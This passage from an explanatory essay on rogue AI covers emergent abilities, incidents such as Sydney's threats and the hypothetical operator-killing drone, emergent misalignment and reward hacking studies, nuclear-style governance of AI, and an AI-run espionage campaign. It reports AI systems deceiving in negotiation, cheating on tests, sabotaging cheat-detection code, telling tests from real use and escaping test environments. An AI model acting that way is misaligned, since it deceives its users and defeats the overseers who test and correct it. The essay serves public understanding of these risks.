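The middle column rises by one digit at a time. The last column stays near zero and then rises sharply, although both describe the same models. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 problems, the weakest model in the table would score zero about nine times in ten, and a researcher might conclude that it could not do the task at all. The digits in a real answer are not quite independent, since a mistake in carrying also makes the next digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this and used the formula as an approximation.

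They tested the explanation on GPT-3. When they counted how many corrections each answer needed, instead of asking only whether it was perfect, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 language tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Finally, they produced an "emergent" ability on purpose, using small image networks whose errors fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the pictures reproduced to within a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the skill all at once.

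Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that such abilities cannot exist. They could not test PaLM, for instance, because Google kept it private. Stanford's publicity was less careful. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), from the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), told readers not to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Schaeffer himself predicted that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming", but the experiments had only explained jumps in earlier systems.

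### Where the dispute stands

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). She considered the abilities still unpredictable because the Stanford team had not shown how to predict which metrics would jump, or when. Jason Wei replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. His point also applies to dangerous tasks. If an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and all of them must succeed, an AI agent may improve steadily at each step, but its overall success rate will follow the last column of the table. The victims would experience a sudden change, though someone who had been measuring the separate steps could have warned them.

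Other researchers found jumps that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues plotted exam scores against a model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text. They scored the exams in three ways, two of which gave credit for assigning a higher probability to the right answer. On all three, performance began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. If they are right, some abilities do have a threshold, but developers can see a model approaching it by tracking its loss. Other teams have tried to find thresholds early by giving small models extra training on a task, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

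Work from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with both explanations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, which a harsh scoring rule could not explain. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes jumps caused by the metric from jumps in which a new mechanism forms inside the model.

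The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a different source of surprise. Models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, without anyone building a larger model. A developer may therefore not know everything a finished model can do. According to the report, experts still disagreed about how unpredictable such leaps are, and it was unclear whether new methods would make them easier to forecast.

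### From unpredicted to hostile

None of this research is about hostility, but the Stanford article on the mirage paper opened with the question of whether a bigger model could become a "completely unpredictable and potentially malevolent actor". In public discussion, people often move in this way from saying that a system surprised its makers to saying that they cannot control it, and then that it is against them, though each step needs its own evidence.

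"Emergent ability" can mean several things, which is part of the trouble. In an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that "emergent" may mean that people failed to predict something, or that something new has come into existence. "Ability" may mean a task people can use the system for, or an inner capacity such as planning. A model might do an unexpected task by recombining patterns from its training text, but people who fear a real Skynet or HAL assume that it has developed a new capacity. London cited tests in which language models solved planning problems but failed once researchers renamed the objects in them, which suggested that the models had been matching patterns. The distinction is still useful, but the tests are weaker evidence about current models because they used models that are now several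 generations old.

Control is a separate matter again, since a system can surprise its operators every day while they can still correct it or switch it off. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines its overseers, from passive loss, in which people stop overseeing it properly. Passive loss requires no hostility at all. ("Hostile" here describes what a system's outputs or actions work towards, and implies nothing about feelings.)

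### Four stories

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook described two chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. The bots first learned from human negotiations and then practised against each other. They were rewarded for good deals but not required to use readable English. When both kept learning at once, their English became garbled, and one repeated "to me" over and over. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they held one bot fixed while the other learned.

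By the end of July, news sites were reporting that Facebook's engineers had panicked and shut down an AI that had invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible and said that changing an experiment's settings was not the same as shutting down an AI. The drift in language was emergent, but the researchers never lost control. Reporters paid less attention to the finding that the bots sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could give it up later as a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic, so it is better evidence of unplanned deception than the garbled English, although it appeared only in a game of bargaining over items such as hats and balls.

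Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* talked to it for two hours and published the transcript. The chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it, told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. When he asked about its darkest wishes, it wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. It also told a student who had published its confidential instructions that its rules were more important than not harming him.

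Sydney is better evidence of hostility than the Facebook bots, because its words were threatening and Microsoft had not ordered them. Still, Roose had steered the chatbot towards disturbing subjects, and a model trained on human writing has many threats and declarations of love to imitate. The chatbot could search the web but had no evident means of carrying out a threat. Microsoft was surprised and embarrassed, but it could still change its product. It said that long conversations could confuse the chatbot, and within days it limited users to five exchanges per session.

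In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that a Google system had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, said the system could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language. Margaret Mitchell, who had once led an AI ethics team at Google, pointed to the company's description of the training data for its PaLM model, in which Bengali made up 0.026% of the text. That is roughly 200 million of the 780 billion tokens.

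Google replied that it had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it specifically to translate. Translation is a good example of an unplanned ability, but it is much less mysterious than a model learning a language absent from its training data. The story supports the claim that what a model has learned can surprise its developers. The broadcast presented it among the worrying mysteries of AI, although it has no bearing on whether AI is hostile or can be controlled.

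In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade a strike. After its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, included the story in its summary, and news outlets around the world reported that an AI had killed its operator in a test.

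The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment". The story is therefore not evidence that any system has behaved this way, but it clearly illustrates how proxy gaming could turn a weapon against its own side, much as Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960. It also fits the popular inference badly, because the imaginary drone is hostile and out of control, yet its behaviour is a predictable result of how its designers awarded points. Hamilton said that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

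### The flash crash

In the Flash Crash of 2010, people briefly lost control of automated systems. The causes are well documented because American regulators spent months investigating them.

On the afternoon of the crash, an investment company began to sell 75,000 stock-index contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This frantic trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, which pushed prices down further. Some shares in well-known companies briefly traded for a penny.

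Each program did roughly what its owner had built it to do. Barrett and colleagues emphasise that control can fail through the interaction of parts that all work as intended. An automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped the slide by halting trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Regulators later introduced wider trading pauses, which limit such crashes without anyone having to predict each one.

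The crash is evidence that unpredicted behaviour can become uncontrollable, at least for a few minutes, but not that it then becomes hostile. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with orders he intended to cancel, and American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash, but that was misuse by a human being. Interacting programs could themselves be hostile in future, as the attack coordinated by OpenAI agents in July 2026 suggests.

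### Emergent misalignment

The best experimental evidence for the step to hostility is a study that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues released in February 2025. They took finished language models and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that included a security flaw and did not mention it. When the researchers then asked the models about unrelated subjects, some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who had only said he was bored.

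The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, meaning answers opposed to human interests, about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected. The original model gave none. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions the team had fixed in advance, so the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary conversation. Betley and colleagues reported a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 in the later version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026.

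*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that models in two comparison groups did not become misaligned. One group was trained on secure code, and the other on the same flawed code but with the user asking for it for educational purposes. The flaws alone therefore cannot explain the effect. It seems to depend on what the examples imply about the coder, who in the harmful set is secretly sabotaging a customer.

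This behaviour was unpredicted and its content was hostile, but it was still controllable, because the researchers had chosen the training data and could compare versions of the model. The hostility came directly from training, without any loss of control. The models also expressed it mainly in text. Writing an answer in favour of enslaving people is very different from planning to do it, though the difference would be smaller for an agent with access to computers.

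Other teams have produced the effect with different data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists studies that used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote roughly halved that share but did not eliminate it.

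In these experiments, researchers had chosen the harmful examples, so the models may have learned only what they were taught. Anthropic addressed this in late 2025 with a study of reward hacking, a form of proxy gaming in which a model cheats on the tests that decide its reward. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where it learned to use them. The model also began to misbehave in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared.

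Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it and at first found that a few good examples removed it almost at once. That result turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. They concluded that the effect was much more brittle than earlier work implied, and that some of the measured misalignment might reflect the datasets and the choice of evaluation rather than a stable change inside the model. In all these studies, researchers produced the effect by changing a model's training, not by making the model larger. Emergent misalignment is therefore "emergent" in a different sense from the abilities that Wei and colleagues described, and it gives little support to warnings that bigger models will turn hostile.

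Brittleness is only partly reassuring, because an effect that comes and goes is hard to test for. *Knowingly Wrong* summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who tried several ways of correcting misaligned models, including further training on harmless data. The models then passed general tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled their original training. A developer who relied on the general tests would have released them as safe.

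## How does rogue AI differ from nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are dangerous because people might decide to use them, whereas a rogue AI would act without anyone deciding that it should. For eighty years, governments have tried to restrain the countries that own nuclear weapons with treaties, inspections and threats of retaliation. Several proposals for controlling AI copy these methods, and their chances of working depend on how similar the two dangers are.

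| Point | Nuclear weapons | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to cause harm | A head of state or a commander | Possibly no person at all |
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips and electricity, but the finished model is a file |
| Counting and inspection | Inspectors can count warheads and weigh material | Inspectors can count chips but cannot measure a model's aims |
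| What deters use | Fear of retaliation | Nothing known deters the system, though threats may deter its builders |
| Speed | Minutes to hours, then years of after-effects | Anything from seconds to years |
| Reversibility | None for the dead | Complete for some failures, none for the worst |
| Peaceful benefit | Power and medicine from related technology | Useful work from the same model |
| Owner | Nine governments | Mostly private companies |
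| Record | Two wartime uses, over 2,000 tests, several near misses | No catastrophe, but experiments and smaller incidents |

### What the differences mean for policy

Nuclear deterrence relies on fear of retaliation, which many strategists credit with keeping leaders from launching a first strike. A rogue AI would have no cities to lose, and although it might avoid actions that would get it switched off, nobody could rely on this without knowing its goals. Threats could still influence the people who decide whether to build such a system.

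Nuclear weapons require fissile material, and its scarcity helps to control them. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know what quantity to look for. Developers of the most capable AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are also scarce. But a finished model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy the model while the developer kept the original. The thief would still need chips to run the copy, but far fewer than the developer used for training.

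Inspectors would also find it hard to assess an AI system once they had found it. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence analyst Peter W. Singer points out that people can count nuclear weapons and understand their physics. A rival's AI is harder to measure, because the size of the rival's data centres is a poor guide to how the AI would perform in battle. Rogue behaviour is harder still to assess, because it depends on what a system would do when nobody is testing it.

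Nuclear policy aims to prevent the first explosion, since nothing can undo it. AI failures vary much more in severity. If an AI system deletes a company's files, the company can restore them from a backup, and regulators can learn from small failures as aviation regulators learn from near collisions. This is a reason to require incident reports, which matter less in nuclear policy. The reports would not help if the first serious failure were too destructive to recover from, or if a system had copied itself to computers its owners could not reach.

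Peaceful and dangerous uses are also easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so a country can keep its reactors and give up any claim to a bomb. There is no such gap between useful and harmful AI models. An agent that can find and repair a network's weak points can also break into it. Governments that offered other countries advanced AI in return for accepting inspections would therefore be giving them the dangerous technology too.

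Private ownership of AI makes some remedies harder and others easier. An arms treaty binds the governments that own the weapons, but an AI treaty would require governments to restrain companies. Individuals can use AI too, much as Bill Joy feared in 2000, and Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026) notes that any teenager now has access to an AI coding agent. But a government can inspect a company on its own soil without a rival's permission.

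The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Nine countries now have about 12,187 warheads, according to a count by the Stockholm research institute cited in Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026). False alarms have also come close to starting a war. In October 1960, an American radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty after its signals bounced off the rising Moon, as RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* recounts. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not pass it on.

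In *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, the columnist Jagannathan (2026) argues that AI is the greater worry because no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But the false alarms of 1960 and 1983 suggest that this was partly luck. By his test, AI would look even safer, since it has never caused a catastrophe. The lack of a past AI catastrophe matters mainly for politics. Governments negotiated the nuclear treaties after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had shown them what they were trying to prevent, while supporters of an AI treaty want one before anything comparable happens.

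### The case for the comparison

People who compare rogue AI with nuclear weapons usually have the worst outcomes in mind. A large nuclear war could kill billions of people, and so could an AI that took control of weapons or essential systems, though the evidence for the nuclear estimate is far better. Few other dangers could kill so many people. Governments may need international agreements on both because no country can protect itself alone.

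Military rivalry supports the comparison with nuclear weapons more firmly. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA y la guerra* (2026), a Spanish version of an *Economist* article, suggests that military AI could prove as powerful as nuclear reactions. It expects armies to give AI more freedom to act because armies that don't use AI will lose to those that do. The writer also shares Norbert Wiener's old worry about a military machine built to "win", and adds that some civilian models have already escaped their test environments.

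Singer agrees that states are racing but thinks this race is worse than the nuclear one. A country needs only enough warheads to retaliate, so China has deterred the United States with about 600, or 16% of the American total of 3,700. Leaders would not accept having 16% of a rival's AI capability, since many believe the winner will take everything. If they are right, or simply keep believing it, rivals will find it harder to agree on limits for AI than on limits for missiles.

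Scientists in both fields have warned about their own work. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. AI researchers now warn about their own products too, but Szilard's colleagues knew how a bomb would work. When some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, others calculated that this was very unlikely, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis in 1946. Researchers who fear a runaway AI have no accepted equations that could confirm or rule out the danger.

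Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for an international AI treaty with inspections, modelled on the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Rim Country Gazette column objects that this makes the nuclear danger sound solved, even though treaties do not cover smaller "tactical" nuclear weapons and Russia has threatened to use them in Ukraine.

### Nuclear war or nuclear winter?

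*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay by critics at Stanford University in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accepts that AI needs an urgent response but argues that it resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, the usual comparison. Nuclear winter may follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight. Harvests would then fail, trade would stop, and people would starve in countries that no missile had hit. The damage would spread through connected systems, and nobody can say exactly where it would end.

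The Stanford essay describes similar chains in AI-made disinformation, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken people's shared sense of what is real. The critics also fear that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack will revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race, leaving governments that expect either instant ruin or total victory with little reason to slow down.

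This describes gradual loss of control well, where people hand over tasks one by one until they can no longer take them back, but it fits rogue AI less well. Most of the essay's examples are misuse or side effects of ordinary products, and an agent that breaks into a power grid would do its damage quickly. Nuclear winter also begins with a war, so a government that feared the winter would still try hardest to prevent the first launch. The comparison does change what else a government might do, because food reserves and backup systems help people survive a long disruption but offer little protection from a blast.

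### An inspection agency for AI

The IAEA began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras, so that any missing quantity should show up in the accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared work, and many countries have since agreed to let them visit undeclared places too. The agency cannot punish a country that cheats, but it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

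When OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar body in 2023, they wanted it to cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and limit how companies could release their models. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might do the accounting:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is helping to train.
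2. The developer keeps a full record of every large training run.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, compare the snapshots with the record, and repeat parts of the training to check that the record is genuine.
4. Governments track the sale of chips, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Sampling makes this practical. If a secret training run had used one chip in 100, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

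Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to nuclear weapons. They think nuclear controls worked because the key materials were rare and easy to trace, and they prefer separate rules for each use of AI. Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors do not need to watch every use, because the largest training runs take place in a few enormous data centres whose demand for electricity is hard to hide.

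That reply is convincing about large training runs, but two problems remain. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would be of little use unless the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI laboratories, opened their own sites. The better precedent is therefore the one Khanna proposes, the treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles. The last of these, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but it expired in February 2026.

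The second problem is what to inspect. The amount of uranium is a fair guide to the danger, but the amount of computing power behind an AI model does not show whether the model will obey its operators. An agency would have to test the model's behaviour as well as inspect the company's chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have increasingly been able to tell a test from real use, so these tests could still miss a rogue system.

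### Non-proliferation through chips

Other proposals try to stop dangerous AI from spreading by controlling the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, 2024) explains that chips are easier to control than data or ideas because large collections of them are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can count them, and very few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. A few governments can therefore restrict the supply of chips, much as the suppliers of uranium and centrifuges restrict theirs. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China since October 2022.

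Smuggling and commercial pressure both weaken export controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, whereas no government takes a share of revenue from sales of weapons-grade uranium.

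A chip limit also loses its force over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for four years, there would be six halvings:

100,000 chips ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 1,600 chips

A project that once needed a huge data centre would then need a fairly ordinary one. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast. Defenders of the controls answer that a delay is still useful because it gives laboratories and governments time to improve their defences. They add that better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the restricted country may remain behind.

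Even a perfect chip policy would deal mainly with misuse and rival states, since a system can go rogue in the best-equipped laboratory of the country that imposes the controls. Chip controls would help more directly against rogue AI if they also let officials limit or shut down very large domestic training runs.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, drew on nuclear deterrence to propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

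They reason that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens other countries whether it succeeds or fails. The rival may become strong enough to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system and put everyone in danger. A threatened country would therefore try to stop the project. It might start with spying and covert sabotage of the training, go on to cyber attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each government expects the others to do this, none should make a bid for sole control of superintelligence.

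Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this situation already exists, because data centres are large and vulnerable. They want governments to make it more stable by telling one another how they would respond to particular steps, and by building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In addition to this deterrent, they recommend controls on chips and better protection for the models.

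MAIM avoids the first difficulty in the table because it threatens the people who build AI rather than the AI itself. But under mutual assured destruction a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it would strike first, relying on its spies to judge how close a research project was to success. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) doubted that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds and feared that such threats would make a crisis more dangerous. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war.

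Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that satellites can reveal a data centre but not a better algorithm, so a government spying on a rival might miss a breakthrough or bomb a harmless project. Sabotage might also fail, because a developer can keep copies of a model elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact red lines, as it did in the Cold War, and that large AI projects are hard to keep secret. They also asked what would work better, since an unrestrained race looks worse and a voluntary agreement needs enforcement. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to restrain governments racing for superintelligence, but MAIM offers less protection against rogue AI in general. The agents that broke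 into other companies' networks in 2026 did so during tests, which no foreign government would have seen as a bid for world power.

AI could upset nuclear deterrence well before superintelligence arrives. *Resilience, Peace and Security* (World Economic Forum, 2018) describes a system that combines drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts to locate an enemy's weapons. A country that believed its rival had such a system might fear losing its missiles in a first strike and take risks to protect them, even if the system worked as intended.

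### AI inside nuclear command

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, psychologist Paul Slovic and security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) argue that existing AI could help cause a nuclear war. In a crisis, it could worsen people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Slovic and Lin (2020) had earlier written that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons, and that social media make such reactions more likely.

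Quist's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* highlights two biases. One is psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. The other is the prominence effect, in which people base their choice on the consideration that is easiest to defend, such as national security, and neglect the rest. An AI summary that listed expected deaths as one figure among dozens might encourage both.

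In the AI Frontiers commentary, Singer rejects the more popular fear that a machine will launch nuclear missiles. He points out that an enemy might fool an AI system with false data, and that the system would have no past war between two nuclear-armed sides to learn from. American law also calls for a person to take part in nuclear decisions. His main argument is that politicians who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court judge will not let it make the most important decision of their lives, and that dictators are even less willing to share power. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an army might not advertise such a project.

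Singer partly disagrees with Slovic and Lin, but he too thinks AI makes nuclear war more likely, through arms races, miscalculation and speed. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. Singer expects manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI to steer around radar and defences, to cut this to less than ten minutes. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard many of the most dangerous ideas, which came up in the first days.

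Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) are less sure that leaders will refuse to delegate a launch. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, they point to Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer. A person still made the final decision, so Perimeter is a precedent only for partial automation. It was meant to make retaliation certain, but they fear that a government might automate its threats to win a confrontation. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small country may be bluffing, so the threat is more credible if a machine will carry it out automatically.

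An experiment tested how more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public responded to automated nuclear threats. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version people controlled the launch, and in the other an automated system did. According to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, the automated threat made the public about 13% more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out, and made members of parliament about 9% more likely to favour backing down. The effects were moderate, and many participants did not change their position. The experiment suggests why a government might want such a system, or might pretend to have one, but it does not suggest that any government would accept the risk.

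Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* suggests that a leader might let a machine decide for a different reason, to escape the judgement of history. This is speculation, but it challenges Singer's assumption that leaders always want to keep the choice for themselves.

Experiments with language models show why delegating nuclear decisions to AI would be reckless. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated crises. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered. The design may have made the games more violent. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that Payne's simulated accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and occurred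 only after a game had reached the nuclear part of the escalation scale. Payne doubts that any country will soon hand over its arsenal to AI. He worries more that commanders with very little time to decide will follow a machine's advice.

### A false report about a ship

Something close to that happened in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified it. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were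 in the air and armed Americans were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

Four sources told CNN about the preparations, and one said the incident "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Biddle (2026) went further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article in The Intercept, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. His account relies on CNN's reporting, which described a plan to board one ship and a risk of armed confrontation. Several more decisions would have had to go wrong before anyone launched a nuclear weapon.

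The AI was answering an analyst's question, so it was not rogue. People also controlled every step, which is why Keating (2026) uses the case in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* to argue that a "human in the loop" is not enough. He blames automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports and to overlook problems it has not flagged. A bad analyst could always have written a false report, but AI made this one quick to produce and gave it a format that officers were used to trusting. Officials caught the error, as Petrov had in 1983. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says no one knows whether an AI would have shown Petrov's restraint. The ship case raises the possibility that Petrov himself would have trusted a more persuasive machine.

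### What Biden and Xi agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on this. They did not sign a treaty, provide for inspections or define "control". Singer thinks they agreed so easily because neither would have considered giving up the decision.

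Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the commitment to every nuclear-armed country, or asking leaders to make separate declarations if they cannot agree on a joint one. Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* calls for a formal pact and notes that Russia would have to join. Verification would be difficult because outside inspectors could not easily tell whether a command centre's software advised officers or decided for them. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July 2026 warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control.

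A promise that humans will make the final launch decision also doesn't cover the information behind it. In Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, the security analyst Erin Dumbacher argues that a faked video or a false AI warning could convince a leader that an attack is coming. She wants people to keep control of early-warning systems as well as launches, at least until engineers can stop AI from inventing facts.

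## How does rogue AI differ from a cyber attack?

Security specialists usually treat a cyber attack as something people do to other people. An attacker with a motive breaks in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in someone's software or settings. Investigators try to identify the attacker, which they call attribution, and the owner patches the flaw. A rogue AI can break into a network through the same flaws, but no person has decided to attack. This changes what investigators look for, whom a court can blame and what a developer can repair.

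### A human attacker with an AI tool

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

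Claude did 80–90% of the work. It surveyed networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could have matched. It also made mistakes, such as reporting credentials that did not exist and presenting public information as secret.

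Although people did little of the work, this was misuse and fits the usual model of a cyber attack well. People chose the targets and wanted the data. Anthropic could name a likely culprit, ban the accounts, warn the victims and work with the authorities. Whether an agent is rogue depends on who set its aim, so an agent can carry out most of an attack without being rogue.

### The attack on Hugging Face

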